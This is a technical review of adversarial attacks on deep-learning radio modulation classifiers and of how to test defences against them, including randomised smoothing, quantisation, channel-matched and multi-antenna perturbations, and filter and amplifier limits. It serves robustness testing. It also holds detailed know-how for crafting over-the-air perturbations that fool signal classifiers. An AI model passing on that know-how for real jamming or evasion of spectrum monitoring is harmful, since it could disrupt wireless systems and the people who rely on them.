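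*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several minimum-norm attacks on image classifiers. One of them adapts PGD by shrinking the budget after each success, expanding it after each failure and recording the smallest perturbation that worked. For each input, the tester keeps the smallest perturbation found by any attack. The robustness curve shows, for each ε, the share of inputs whose smallest recorded perturbation is larger than ε, and further searching can lower this curve but not raise it.

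This means some comparisons need little computation. If a new network's curve after a short search already lies below an older network's curve after a long one, the new network appears less robust at every budget, since a longer search could only lower its curve further.

Scionis and colleagues tested 30 image classifiers, most of them trained to resist attack. For one of these, AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks, reduced accuracy to 20.3% at the usual L2 budget, while their combination reduced it to 15.5%. Under L∞, AutoAttack did slightly better on average. They suggest that researchers have refined L∞ attacks because they use that norm so often. If so, radio testers have more reason to be careful with ready-made L2 attacks, which seem to have more room for improvement.

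The search budget was 12,000 passes through the network per input, counting both forward and backward passes. An automatic procedure divided this budget among the L2 attacks, giving 4,000 passes to random restarts, 4,700 to runs aimed at a particular wrong class, and 3,300 to the basic attacks. The targeted runs still counted any wrong answer as a success. A test with one start and no targeted runs omits the methods that received most of the budget.

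The rankings also depended on the budget. Under L2, 17 of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places as the budget changed. Rankings of radio classifiers can also change with the budget. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) trained modulation classifiers on copies of signals with added Gaussian noise. Of two networks trained with slightly different amounts of noise, one was more accurate under weak perturbations and the other under strong ones.

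A single budget can also hide where a defence stops working. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, a 2024 paper, tests a defence that combines rejection of suspicious inputs with two changes to training. These are its accuracies under a single-step attack:

| Modulation | No defence, PNR −10 dB | Defence, PNR −10 dB | Defence, PNR 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-SSB | 16% | 98% | 59% |
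| 8PSK | 1% | 54% | 6% |
| QPSK | 2% | 31% | 2% |
| BPSK | 64% | 66% | 7% |
| PAM4 | 86% | 83% | 46% |

At −10 dB, the defence greatly helped AM-SSB and 8PSK, made almost no difference to BPSK and slightly harmed PAM4. At 0 dB, it left the three PSK schemes almost unprotected, and a stronger attack would probably lower the figures further.

The tester should draw a separate curve for each SNR, so that a reader can see how much noise reduced accuracy and how much further the attack reduced it. At a fixed SNR, the same curve can be plotted against either PSR or PNR.

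Dividing the results more finely requires enough test examples in each group. Testing on half of RML2016.10a leaves 500 examples for each modulation at each SNR, so an accuracy of 50% in one of these groups has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

Scionis and colleagues also rank networks by the area under the curve, which avoids choosing one budget. For radio, the result depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If the axis shows the L2 norm and ends at a PSR of 0 dB, the range from −20 to 0 dB takes up 90% of it, so strong attacks dominate the ranking. An axis in decibels gives each 10 dB the same weight. Scionis and colleagues warn that their attacks all rely on gradients and so don't faithfully test defences that mask gradients.

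### Testing a defence that quantises the signal

This problem arises with the defence in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026), which uses vector quantisation to replace parts of a network's internal representation with entries from a learned list. The network reduces a signal of 1,024 complex samples to 64 choices from a list of 128 entries, or 448 bits. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic hope that this compression will preserve the modulation and remove the perturbation.

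They test two designs. The first is a classifier with the quantiser inside it. The second uses a separate network to compress the signal in the same way and rebuild it before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The attacks are FGSM and PGD with an L∞ bound, on six types of signal with little noise.

PGD with ε = 0.1 reduced the quantised classifier's accuracy from 99.5% on clean signals to about 90%, and an ordinary classifier's from 100% to about 33%. The second design kept over 95% accuracy under small to medium perturbations. With a similar front end that lacked the quantiser, accuracy fell to 54% under PGD.

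The attack on the first design used the quantised classifier's own weights. For the second design, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic describe attacking the ordinary classifier and then passing the perturbed signal through the front end. They don't describe an attack on the two together, so this attacker apparently doesn't know about the defence. Yet they assume attackers with full knowledge because so many models are now public, and by that reasoning the front end could be public too. They conclude that the second design resists attack slightly better, but its test seems to have been easier.

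The results for the first design may also be too favourable. The quantiser chooses an entry from a list, which is a jump like rounding, and it chooses partly at random, so the gradient can be missing or noisy. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic don't explain how the attack obtained a gradient through the quantiser or how many steps PGD took. PGD's success against the ordinary classifier doesn't show that it worked on the quantised one.

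An adaptive test wouldn't be hard to build. The quantiser was trained with a smooth approximation of the random choice, and an attacker could use the same approximation to get a gradient. Averaging that gradient over many random choices at each step would reduce the noise. For the second design, the tester should compute the gradient through both the front end and the classifier. The tester should also compute perturbations on the ordinary classifier and try them on the quantised one.

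So far, the results show only that the front end removes much of a perturbation made without knowledge of the front end, and that the quantised classifier withstands two particular attacks on clean, strong signals. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic do not report a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), but if their normalisation gives the signals an average power of 1, ε = 0.1 limits the PSR to at most −17 dB.

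### Randomised smoothing

Attacks can only show that a network is vulnerable, whereas randomised smoothing can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. The receiver adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n input values, runs the network, and repeats this many times. It then outputs the most common answer. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024), a paper on modulation classification, notes that the size of the guaranteed region, called the certified radius, has a simple formula.

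Suppose the network gives the most common answer with probability p when noise is added. The guarantee is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where R is the certified radius in L2, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of Gaussian values lie. The formula comes from the least favourable case, in which a flat boundary separates the signal from all the wrong answers. If the network is right with probability p, that boundary must be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations away. A perturbation has to move the signal all the way to the boundary before wrong answers become as common as right ones.

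To convert the guarantee to power, divide the perturbation's energy by the energy of the smoothing noise, nσ²:

$$\frac{R^2}{n\sigma^2} = \frac{\left[\Phi^{-1}(p)\right]^2}{n}$$

For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. With 256 input values, the ratio of perturbation power to noise power is 2.33²/256 = 0.021, so the certified perturbation is about 17 dB weaker than the smoothing noise. If that noise is 10 dB below the signal, the guarantee covers perturbations up to a PSR of −27 dB. To certify a PSR of −10 dB, the noise would have to be 7 dB stronger than the signal. O'Shea and colleagues' classifiers were right only about half the time at an SNR of −6 dB, so few signals could reach a probability of 0.99 under that much noise.

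The receiver also has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99, it needs 299 runs that all give the same answer.

Kim and colleagues used 20 runs per signal. In one example, an attack had made the network classify a QAM64 signal as QAM16. With smoothing, 14 runs gave QAM64 and 6 gave QAM16. A split at least that uneven would occur 11.5% of the time if both answers were equally likely, so the receiver returned no classification. At least 15 of the 20 runs would have had to agree. In another example, all 20 runs gave the correct answer, and they call the result certified with 95% confidence.

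That confidence concerns which answer is most common under noise, and they report no certified radius. If all 20 votes agree, p is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, which certifies perturbations about 23 dB weaker than the smoothing noise. They also say that smoothing only slightly increases the noise already in the signal, so the smoothing noise must be weaker than the receiver's own. The certified PNR would then be below −23 dB, far lower than in most published attacks.

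Smoothing may still stop perturbations beyond the certified radius, but without a guarantee. When Flowers and colleagues added noise with half the perturbation's power to an attacked BPSK signal, the network's answer became correct on average. Noise didn't correct the answer in their QPSK, 8PSK and QAM16 examples. An attack that tests this protection should average its gradient over many draws of the smoothing noise.

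An L2 certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, whatever its shape and however the attacker found it. But the radius is measured at the receiver's input, so a jammer can exceed it by moving closer, without increasing its transmit power. Ordinary changes to a signal can exceed it too. A certificate for a PSR of −27 dB covers a phase rotation of only 2.6 degrees, and a small timing or frequency error can fall outside it. The certificate also applies only to changes made before the receiver adds the smoothing noise, so it offers no protection against a malicious program that alters the data afterwards. A certified answer can still be wrong, so a test should report the share of signals that are both correctly classified and certified at each PSR.

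## Putting the radio channel between attacker and network

The attacks in the last section add δ straight to the network's input. An attacker with an antenna can only transmit δ, and the channel changes its strength and phase on the way. Papers on this case usually write the received signal as

$$r = H_t x + H_a \delta + n$$

This is the earlier separate-emitter equation in different notation. Here x is the transmitted signal instead of the network's input, H_t is the sender's channel to the receiver, H_a is the attacker's channel to the receiver, and n is still noise.

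Both channels, H_t and H_a, are usually modeled as diagonal matrices with one complex number h_k for each sample. The magnitude of h_k scales the sample's amplitude, and its angle rotates the phase. A diagonal matrix leaves out echoes because each received sample depends on only one transmitted sample. The stored examples in RML2016.10a already contain H_t x + n, so a tester only has to simulate H_a and add H_a δ.

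### What a wrong phase costs

We can write the gradient of the loss as one complex number g_k per sample, with the derivative with respect to I as its real part and the derivative with respect to Q as its imaginary part. A small perturbation Δ at the network's input raises the loss by the real part of Σ g_k* Δ_k, where the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. As before, the best direct-access perturbation of length ρ is ρg/‖g‖, which raises the loss by ρ‖g‖.

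Suppose that an attacker transmits this perturbation and the channel rotates every sample by an angle φ without weakening it. The loss then rises by

$$\mathrm{Re}\sum_k g_k^*\, e^{j\varphi}\, \rho\, \frac{g_k}{\|g\|} = \rho\,\|g\|\cos\varphi$$

A phase rotation of 60 degrees halves the perturbation's effect, and a rotation of 90 degrees removes it. At 180 degrees, the perturbation lowers the loss and makes the right answer more likely. At a 2.4 GHz carrier frequency, the wavelength is 12.5 cm, so moving the attacker's antenna 3 cm further away rotates the phase by about 90 degrees. The received power is the same at every angle, so the PSR and PNR stay the same even when the attack stops working.

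### The best perturbation for a known channel

An attacker who knows H_a can correct for it. With a transmit energy of at most P, the attacker wants to maximise the real part of Σ g_k* h_k δ_k. This is the inner product of δ with a vector whose entries are h_k* g_k, and for a fixed length of δ it is largest when δ points along that vector:

$$\delta = \sqrt{P}\,\frac{H_a^* g}{\|H_a^* g\|}$$

This matched perturbation raises the loss by √P ‖H_a* g‖. The conjugate cancels the channel's rotation, and it also puts more power into the samples that the channel carries well. (If the channel has echoes, H_a* becomes the conjugate transpose.)

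The obvious alternative is channel inversion, which divides each g_k by h_k so that the perturbation arrives with exactly the shape it would have under direct access. To do that, the attacker has to spend most of its power on the samples that the channel carries worst. Take two samples with gains of 1 and 0.1, a gradient of length 1 with equal entries, and P = 1:

| How the attacker forms δ | Share of power spent on the weak sample | First-order effect |
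|---|---|---|
| Matched to the channel | 1% | 0.71 |
| Phase corrected, equal power | 50% | 0.55 |
| Channel inverted | 99% | 0.14 |

The matched perturbation has five times the effect of the inverted one, a difference of 14 dB. Correcting only the phase is 2 dB less effective than matching, so in this example knowing the phases helps the attacker far more than knowing the gains.

If h_k is the same for the whole window, all three methods produce the same δ. This is probably usual for short windows. At a million samples per second, 128 samples last 0.13 milliseconds, and a car at 30 metres per second moves less than 4 mm in that time. Simulations in which every sample fades independently therefore exaggerate both the harm done by inversion and how much an attacker has to know.

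### Attacks through a simulated channel

Kim and colleagues compared these methods against VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 10 dB. Their H_a combines three effects:

- Rayleigh fading, the random variation that arises when many reflections overlap.
- Path loss, with an exponent of 2.7 (typical of a city) and a distance ten times the reference distance.
- Shadowing, the slower random variation that buildings and other obstacles cause.

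At low PNR, the matched attack lowered accuracy substantially, while the channel-blind attack had almost no effect. The inverted attack was less effective than the matched one, as expected from the two-sample example.

They also tried a compromise that minimises the squared difference between the received perturbation and γ times the direct-access one. It transmits

$$\delta_k \propto \frac{h_k^*}{|h_k|^2+\lambda}\,\delta_k^{\text{direct}}$$

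where the power limit determines λ. With λ near zero this is inversion, and with a large λ it approaches the matched perturbation. A γ of 1.2 worked better than a γ of 1, perhaps because a more ambitious target forces λ up and moves the attack towards matching.

The strongest attack for most PNRs was an untargeted matched attack. It takes several gradient steps, passing each through H_a before computing the next gradient, and then transmits their sum, scaled to the power limit. A tester who runs PGD can do the same by including H_a in the model, and the software will apply the conjugate automatically.

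Kim and colleagues call the matched attack "maximum received perturbation power", but the name isn't quite accurate. To maximise received power, an attacker would put all the transmit power into the single sample with the highest gain, regardless of the gradient there.

Kim and colleagues limit the energy of the transmitted δ, but don't say whether their perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) uses the perturbation's power before or after the channel. The received power seems more likely, because with a path-loss exponent of 2.7, power falls by 27 dB over ten times the distance, and a perturbation transmitted at the noise level would typically arrive far too weak to matter. Their formula, as printed, applies the exponent to the amplitude, which doubles the loss to 54 dB. Sinha and Soysal, in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, correct this with a square root and define PNR at the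 receiver.

### Knowing only the channel's distribution

An attacker rarely knows H_a exactly, so Kim and colleagues also tested an attacker that knows only the channel's distribution. It draws a set of random channels, computes a perturbation matched to each, and transmits the first principal component of these perturbations, much as Sadeghi and Larsson built a universal perturbation from many signals. This attack was much weaker than one that used the exact channel. Replacing the principal component with a neural network that summarises the draws made little difference.

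Under Rayleigh fading, weak results are to be expected. Each h_k is a zero-mean complex Gaussian, so if the samples fade independently, the received perturbation h_k δ_k is Gaussian noise with average power |δ_k|² at sample k (ignoring path loss and shadowing). The attacker can choose where in the window this noise is strongest but cannot control its phase, which provides most of the benefit of a designed perturbation. The perturbations computed for different draws also have hardly any direction in common for the principal component to capture.

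The attack was also weaker when the attacker did not know the network. When Kim and colleagues computed the perturbation on a substitute with one extra hidden layer, it did about as much damage at high PNR as the channel-blind attack. Sadeghi and Larsson had found almost no loss from using a substitute, but they tested without a channel between the attacker and the network.

Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, build a stronger attack from the same limited knowledge, channel distribution information (CDI). They train a generator to produce a new perturbation for each transmission, and pass each one through a randomly drawn channel during training. One additional network pushes the received perturbation toward Gaussian noise, and another toward a direct-access perturbation. The generator needed about 3 dB less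 received PNR than Kim and colleagues' method for the same drop in accuracy. If the simulated samples fade independently with random phases, this gain can come only from a better choice of where in the window to put the power. If the channel stayed constant over the window, a generator would have more to learn, and the comparison might turn out differently.

### Misjudging the distance

In their paper on robustness, Sinha and Soysal examine what happens when the attacker misjudges the path loss. An attacker with exact channel knowledge adjusts its power to deliver a PNR of 0 dB at any distance. An attacker with only statistical knowledge assumes a distance of 10 and always transmits at the same power:

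| Actual distance | Transmit power, exact channel known | Transmit power, distance assumed to be 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 dB | 4 dB |
| 4 | −7 dB | 4 dB |
| 10 | 4 dB | 4 dB |
| 64 | 26 dB | 4 dB |
| 100 | 30 dB | 4 dB |

At a distance of 100, the second attacker's perturbation arrives about 26 dB weaker than intended, and the attack fails. At a distance of 1, it arrives 28 dB too strong, so the attack works but is easy to detect. Errors in the path-loss exponent have the same effect. At the assumed distance of 10, each increase of 1 in the exponent weakens the received perturbation by another 10 dB.

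Sinha and Soysal conclude that channel-aware attacks aren't robust. Whether distance makes them fragile depends on how much the attacker cares about stealth, because an attacker who doesn't mind detection can transmit with 20 dB to spare. Unknown phases are a more serious obstacle, since even in simulations without path loss, the attacker with only statistical knowledge of the channel did much worse than the one who knew it exactly.

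The horizontal axis of their graphs is given as received PNR, yet the channel-blind attack has a different curve for each distance. Path loss only scales the perturbation, so distance shouldn't matter at a given received PNR. The axis therefore seems to show the PNR the attacker aimed for, and the weaker results at long range partly reflect a weaker received perturbation. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by measuring ‖H_a δ‖² for every draw.

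### Several receivers

A perturbation matched to one receiver's channel arrives at another with the wrong phases. Kim and colleagues confirmed this with two receivers whose networks had the same design but different training sets. The attack designed for one had no effect on the other. To fool both with one transmission, they add up the matched directions:

$$\delta \propto w_1 H_1^* g_1 + w_2 H_2^* g_2$$

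Here H_1 and H_2 are the channels to the two receivers, g_1 and g_2 are the gradients of their networks, and w_1 and w_2 are weights. This method worked better at every PNR than designing a complete perturbation for each receiver and adding the results. Equal weights were best when both channels had the same statistics. When one channel's fading had twice the variance, the best weights tested gave that receiver a third of the total and the other receiver, which was harder to reach, two thirds.

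Under the linear estimate, an attacker loses 3 dB by targeting two receivers instead of one if their channels are independent. The two matched directions are then nearly perpendicular, so an attacker that splits its power equally between them has 1/√2 of the full effect on each network. For m receivers, the loss is 10 log₁₀ m dB, or 10 dB for ten. A defender who combines the answers of receivers in different places can therefore force the attacker to use more power, as long as the attacker has to fool most of them. Testers should count such an attack as successful only if it changes the combined answer.

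### Several antennas

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* that whether more antennas help the attacker depends on how the attacker uses them. Their simulations kept the total transmit power fixed and used the same kind of channel at an SNR of 10 dB.

Dividing the power among unsynchronised attackers, each with one antenna and its own wrong class to aim for, didn't lower accuracy any further. For a single attacker with two antennas, giving more power to the weaker antenna was less effective than having only one antenna. Choosing the better antenna for the whole window helped slightly. Switching to the stronger antenna for each sample was by far the most effective method tested, and it improved further with more antennas. In a control test, Gaussian noise sent with the same switching did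 little damage.

The linear estimate suggests that the attack would be even stronger if every antenna transmitted its own matched perturbation, H_i* g, simultaneously and with the same scaling. The contributions arrive in phase, so two antennas with equally strong channels gain 3 dB over one. Picking the stronger of two independently fading antennas for each sample gains only 1.8 dB on average, because the stronger one has 1.5 times the average power.

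Kim and colleagues tested an attack that transmits from both antennas, with more power on the better one, but at best it performed about as well as an attack from a single antenna. This may be because the amplitude weights in the printed algorithm add up to 1. Two equal antennas then each transmit at half amplitude, which is a quarter of the power, so together they use only half of the permitted total. Using the full permitted power would have added the missing 3 dB.

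Switching antennas for each sample also helps only if the channel fades quickly. If the channel stays constant over the window, the same antenna is always stronger. Transmitting from all antennas in phase would still have an advantage in that case, so a worst-case test should include it.

### Noise, frequency errors and timing

In the simulations of H_a above, the perturbation arrives perfectly aligned with the signal. Flowers and colleagues studied the effect of imperfect alignment, using a sender that alters its own transmission with FGSM.

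Noise alone weakened the attack for three of the four modulations tested. With a perturbation 8 dB below a BPSK signal, an eavesdropper that received the signal without noise was wrong nearly every time. At an SNR of 10 dB, it was right 20% of the time, and the sender had to raise the perturbation to 4 dB below the signal to bring the eavesdropper's accuracy close to zero.

Minimum-norm attacks are especially vulnerable to channel noise because they stop just past the point where the network's answer changes. A little fresh noise pushes the signal back across that point about half of the time, so an attacker who transmits a perturbation needs to make it somewhat larger than the minimum.

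Flowers and colleagues tested frequency errors on a network trained with offsets of up to 1% of the sampling rate. Without an attack, the network handled such offsets well. Under attack, an offset of only 0.1%, the smallest they tested, restored about 10 percentage points of accuracy. This offset rotates the signal by 46 degrees over 128 samples, and the rotation continues from one window to the next, so after eight windows the starting phase has gone through almost a full turn. This may be why such a small offset made a difference. The perturbation rotates with the signal, so their relative phase never changes. The attack weakens because FGSM computed its gradient for the unrotated signal, and the network's gradient for a rotated signal isn't just a rotated copy of that gradient.

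Attacking from a separate emitter is harder because its oscillator differs from the sender's. At a carrier frequency of 2.4 GHz and a million samples per second, an offset of 0.1% of the sample rate is a mismatch of 0.4 parts per million, and cheap oscillators are often off by ten parts per million or more. At ten parts per million, the perturbation would rotate in phase about three times relative to the signal within one window, and its first-order effect would almost cancel out. An attacker can avoid this by measuring the sender's carrier frequency and correcting its own.

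The same experiments produced the earlier result that a four-sample time shift restored about 20 points of accuracy. Shifts longer than one symbol (8 samples) did not weaken the attack further. A tester can therefore cover most of the effect by trying every shift within one symbol, though this matters less for universal perturbations.

### Averaging over random channels

An attack that has to work under unknown conditions should maximise the average loss over those conditions:

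$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2^2 \le P}\; \mathbb{E}_{H_a,\,n}\big[L(\theta,\; H_t x + H_a\delta + n,\; y)\big]$$

Sinha and Soysal train their generator on an average of this kind. PGD can approximate the average for a single δ by drawing a few dozen channels at each step and averaging the gradients. The same draws can include random delays and frequency errors. If the sender alters its own signal, the channel multiplies x + δ instead of δ alone.

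The tester should then measure accuracy on new draws that the attack didn't use. Several choices affect the result:

- **Number of draws.** Flowers and colleagues ran 100 trials for each frequency or time offset and 10,000 for each noise level. If an attack succeeds on half of the channels, 100 draws leave a standard error of 5 percentage points. Testing thousands of signals through the same channel doesn't reduce the error that comes from having only one channel.
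- **Fixed transmit power or fixed received power.** Fixing the transmit power shows what a particular device would achieve. Rescaling every draw to the same received PNR removes differences in strength and shows how much damage the wrong phases do.
- **What "average PNR" means.** If shadowing has a standard deviation of 8 dB, the average received power is 7.4 dB above the median, because a few very strong draws dominate it. About 82% of draws then fall below the average. A test at an average PNR of 0 dB mostly uses much weaker perturbations than the figure suggests, so the median is a better description.

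An average success rate may also not account for repeated attempts. If an attack works on 20% of channels and the channel changes independently between attempts, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time. Repeated attempts help the attacker against a receiver that grants access after a single match, but much less against one that takes a vote over many windows.

The distribution of simulated channels also has to resemble the real one. Independent fading for each sample, without echoes, is easy to simulate but seldom realistic. In Wi-Fi sensing, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes limited their perturbations to patterns across time, frequency and antennas that resemble what propagation and receiver processing can produce. Their attacks succeeded less often with these limits, and they conclude that unrestricted digital tests may overstate the practical danger.

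Some reduction in attack success was to be expected, since a limit can only remove options from an ideal attacker. The size of the reduction is uncertain because Gopalakrishnan and Hailes didn't optimise the perturbations through a complete model of the channel and receiver. They explain that some processing steps have no usable gradient, and suggest that a standard differentiable approximation of the channel would help. An attacker with such a model might regain some of the lost success.

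### Does the channel protect the classifier?

An attacker who knows H_a and has enough power can invert the channel and deliver any perturbation that works with direct access, unless some h_k is exactly zero. The channel determines how much power and knowledge this takes, but it doesn't remove any weakness from the network.

An attacker may be able to learn H_a, the channel from itself to the receiver, more easily than the simulations imply. The receiver's clean input depends only on the sender's channel, so knowing that input doesn't give the attacker H_a, although Kim and colleagues assume it does. But if the receiver also transmits on the same frequency, the attacker can estimate H_a by listening, since propagation is the same in both directions (apart from differences in the electronics). The attacker can't do this with an eavesdropper that never transmits. Such an eavesdropper has the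 best protection against a separate emitter, but less against a sender that alters its own signal, because signal and perturbation then travel through the same channel and keep their relative phase.

If the channel is constant over each window, an attacker that doesn't know the phase can rotate its perturbation by 90 degrees from one window to the next. In every group of four windows, one perturbation then arrives within 45 degrees of the right phase and keeps at least 71% of its first-order effect. With 3 dB more power, the attacker could fool roughly one window in four without measuring the channel, provided it has matched the sender's carrier frequency.

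If an attack that ignores the channel fails, that is weak evidence that the classifier is safe. The tester should run one attack designed using the exact channel and another using only the channel's distribution, both at the same perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) at the receiver. If only the second fails, the classifier's safety depends on the attacker not learning the exact channel, and the tester should explain what would prevent that.

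## Limiting the perturbation to what can be transmitted

Even with a power limit and a simulated channel, an attacker can use waveforms that a real radio couldn't send, or that the receiver would filter out before they reached the network. Flowers and colleagues did not test the limits imposed by the receiver's filter, the power amplifier or the converter. A tester can include each of these as a constraint on δ or as a processing step between δ and the network.

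### Bandwidth and filters

A signal occupies only part of the frequency range that its samples can represent. Flowers and colleagues' signals have 8 samples per symbol and a roll-off of 0.35, so their spectrum is 35% wider than the symbol rate and occupies 1.35/8, or 17%, of the range. A receiver that has isolated the signal will normally have filtered out the rest of the range, which holds little besides noise.

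The constraint is that δ has no energy outside the signal's band. To impose it, the tester takes the Fourier transform of δ, sets every frequency outside the band to zero and transforms back:

$$\Pi_B\,\delta = F^{-1} M F\,\delta$$

Here F is the Fourier transform, scaled so that it preserves energy, and M is a diagonal matrix with ones for frequencies in the band and zeros elsewhere. The result is the in-band perturbation closest to δ in L2.

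Suppose a signal has an energy of 128 and the perturbation has an energy of 1.28, which gives a PSR of −20 dB. If only a quarter of the perturbation's energy lies in band, the projection leaves 0.32, and the PSR falls by 6 dB to −26 dB. With Flowers and colleagues' signals, a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would lose 7.7 dB.

Ignoring the filter reduces the attack's effect by more than this. Suppose that δ follows the gradient g and that a quarter of the gradient's energy is in band. After filtering, δ raises the loss by a quarter as much as it would have without the filter, because three quarters of the sum g·δ came from frequencies that the filter removed. An attacker who puts all its power in band achieves half of the unfiltered effect. The filter is therefore equivalent to a power loss of 12 dB for the first attacker and 6 dB for the second.

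In PGD with an L2 bound, projecting the random start and each gradient onto the allowed band is enough, because adding in-band steps and scaling down the total can't create new frequencies. The tester should also filter the continuous signal before cutting it into windows, since a real filter's output depends partly on samples from before the window.

*Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2022) uses a softer constraint. Its attack minimises the share of the perturbation's energy that falls outside the signal's spectrum, while keeping the perturbation within an L∞ limit and requiring it to change the classifier's answer. This suits a transmitter that may leak a little power into neighbouring channels, but the tester has to report how much leakage remains.

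Neither version suits every receiver. If a wideband monitor passes unfiltered samples to its network, out-of-band perturbations also reach the network, so the tester should allow them.

### An attack designed to survive the filter

*Dual-Domain Constraints* measures most clearly how a filter affects ordinary attacks. The sender alters its own signal and, because it knows the signal's bandwidth, can guess the eavesdropper's filter. The signals come from a dataset of 26 modulations with 2 samples per symbol, and they occupy about 135 kHz of the 200 kHz sampled.

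The attack adapts PGD. At each of ten steps, it filters the gradient, takes its sign and adds a small multiple to the signal. It then computes a heat map of the samples that most influence the classifier, scaled from 0 to 1, and deletes the perturbation wherever the map is below 0.6. The results below are for a PSR of −20 dB and an SNR of 18 dB:

| Attack | Signals misclassified, no filter | Signals misclassified, 135 kHz filter | Loss in PSR |
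|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 41.1% | 1.6 dB |
| PGD | 97.7% | 44.6% | 1.4 dB |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.0% | 45.3% | 1.3 dB |
| Minimum-power attack | 92.6% | 44.1% | 1.5 dB |
| Limited in time and frequency | 92.8% | 90.2% | 0.3 dB |

The filter removed only 25 to 31% of the ordinary perturbations' power but more than halved their success. Lost power alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The network was probably most sensitive to frequencies outside the signal's band, which the filter suppresses. The PSR after the filter, which the paper proposes as a measure of concealment, is therefore a poor guide to how much damage an attack will do.

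The constrained attack also worked against three other filter designs and bandwidths of up to 155 kHz, with success rates of 88 to 90%. An eavesdropper could try a filter narrower than 135 kHz, but it would remove part of the signal itself.

Only the new attack accounted for the filter, so this comparison with the other four favours it. The fairest comparison would have used ordinary PGD with the filter included in the model. The paper shows that a filter is a weak defence against an attacker who expects it, but not how much the time limit contributed, because no attack in the comparison was limited in frequency alone.

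The band limit isn't exact either, because taking the sign of a filtered gradient and cutting the perturbation off abruptly in time both create new frequencies. About 6% of the perturbation's power fell outside the filter's passband. A tester who needs a strict limit can use L2 steps and apply the projection last.

### Peak power

A waveform with high peaks forces the operator to turn down the whole transmission to stay below the amplifier's maximum output. Engineers describe this with the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR), the power of the strongest sample divided by the average power. For a sender that alters its own signal s, the constraint is

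$$\max_k |s_k+\delta_k| \le A$$

where A is the largest amplitude that the amplifier can deliver. For a separate emitter, the limit applies to |δ_k| alone, which makes it the complex L∞ norm described earlier.

If a signal has a constant amplitude of 1 and the PSR is −20 dB, a perturbation spread evenly changes each sample by 0.1 and raises the peak to at most 1.1, an increase of 0.8 dB. Putting the same energy into one sample in 16 changes each of those samples by 0.4, and the peak can reach 1.4, an increase of 2.9 dB. A sender already at its amplifier's limit would then have to transmit at about half power. Deleting parts of a perturbation, as the heat map method does, has the same drawback if the attacker keeps the same PSR.

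To impose the limit, the tester scales every sample of s + δ whose magnitude exceeds A down to A, keeping its phase. This clipping creates energy outside the band, and removing that energy can raise the peaks again. Alternating the two projections many times brings the perturbation towards one that satisfies both limits, provided the clean signal satisfies them. The waveform can also peak between samples, so the tester should check it at several times the original sampling rate.

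### Amplifier distortion and converter resolution

Even below its maximum, an amplifier doesn't strengthen large amplitudes as much as small ones. A simple model of this is

$$a(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{1+|x|^2/A^2}}$$

which the tester can insert between s + δ and the channel. The function is smooth, so PGD can compute gradients through it.

At |x| = A, the model weakens the signal by 3 dB. It weakens a small change in amplitude by 9 dB, because the curve is flattening, but a small change in phase by only 3 dB. Relative to the signal, the amplitude change loses 6 dB and the phase change loses nothing. Perturbations that only rotate samples, like the Phase Attack described earlier, should therefore survive an overdriven amplifier better than the rest. (Real amplifiers also shift the phase of strong samples, which this model leaves out.)

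An attacker usually knows its own amplifier and can compensate for its distortion by applying the opposite distortion to the waveform beforehand. This works only up to the amplifier's maximum output, so the peak limit is a firmer constraint than the distortion. Distortion also spreads energy into neighbouring frequencies, so the tester should measure the occupied bandwidth after the amplifier.

Converters round each I and Q value to one of a fixed number of levels. With b bits and a range from −1 to 1, the levels are 2^(1−b) apart, and every transmitted or recorded value must be one of them. The attack should ignore this rounding when computing gradients, as it would if the rounding were a defence.

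For a tone that fills the range of an 8-bit converter, the rounding error is about 50 dB weaker than the tone. A perturbation at a PSR of −20 dB is then 30 dB above the error, so rounding hardly matters. With 4 bits, the margin is only about 6 dB. A weak signal recorded next to a strong one uses only part of the range, so the rounding error is larger relative to that signal. Rounding matters most for attacks at very low PSRs, but even there the receiver's noise often exceeds the rounding error.

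### Detecting perturbations from their statistics

A perturbation that a radio can transmit may still leave traces in the signal's statistics. In *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) made an early attempt to use these traces to detect attacks. They reasoned that each modulation has a characteristic peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR) and that an attack would disturb it. A channel that scales every sample equally leaves the ratio unchanged, so the receiver doesn't need to know how far away the transmitter is, but echoes would change the ratio.

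They computed the PAPR of simulated 1,024-sample recordings before and after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1, then compared the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between two distributions and gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution.

With 50 attacked and 50 clean recordings, the p-values were below 0.001 for BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK, but the p-value for QAM16 was 0.24, too high to indicate an attack. With 200 of each, the QAM16 p-value fell to 0.014. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller explain that QAM16 needs more than 1,024 samples to give a stable PAPR.

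In one control comparison, two sets of 50 clean BPSK recordings gave a p-value of 0.0044, so a receiver that raised an alarm for values below 0.01 would have raised a false alarm. P-values for two sets from the same distribution are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a high value in one control doesn't show that the test is reliable, although Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller say that control values should ideally be close to 1. Repeating the control many times would give the false-alarm rate.

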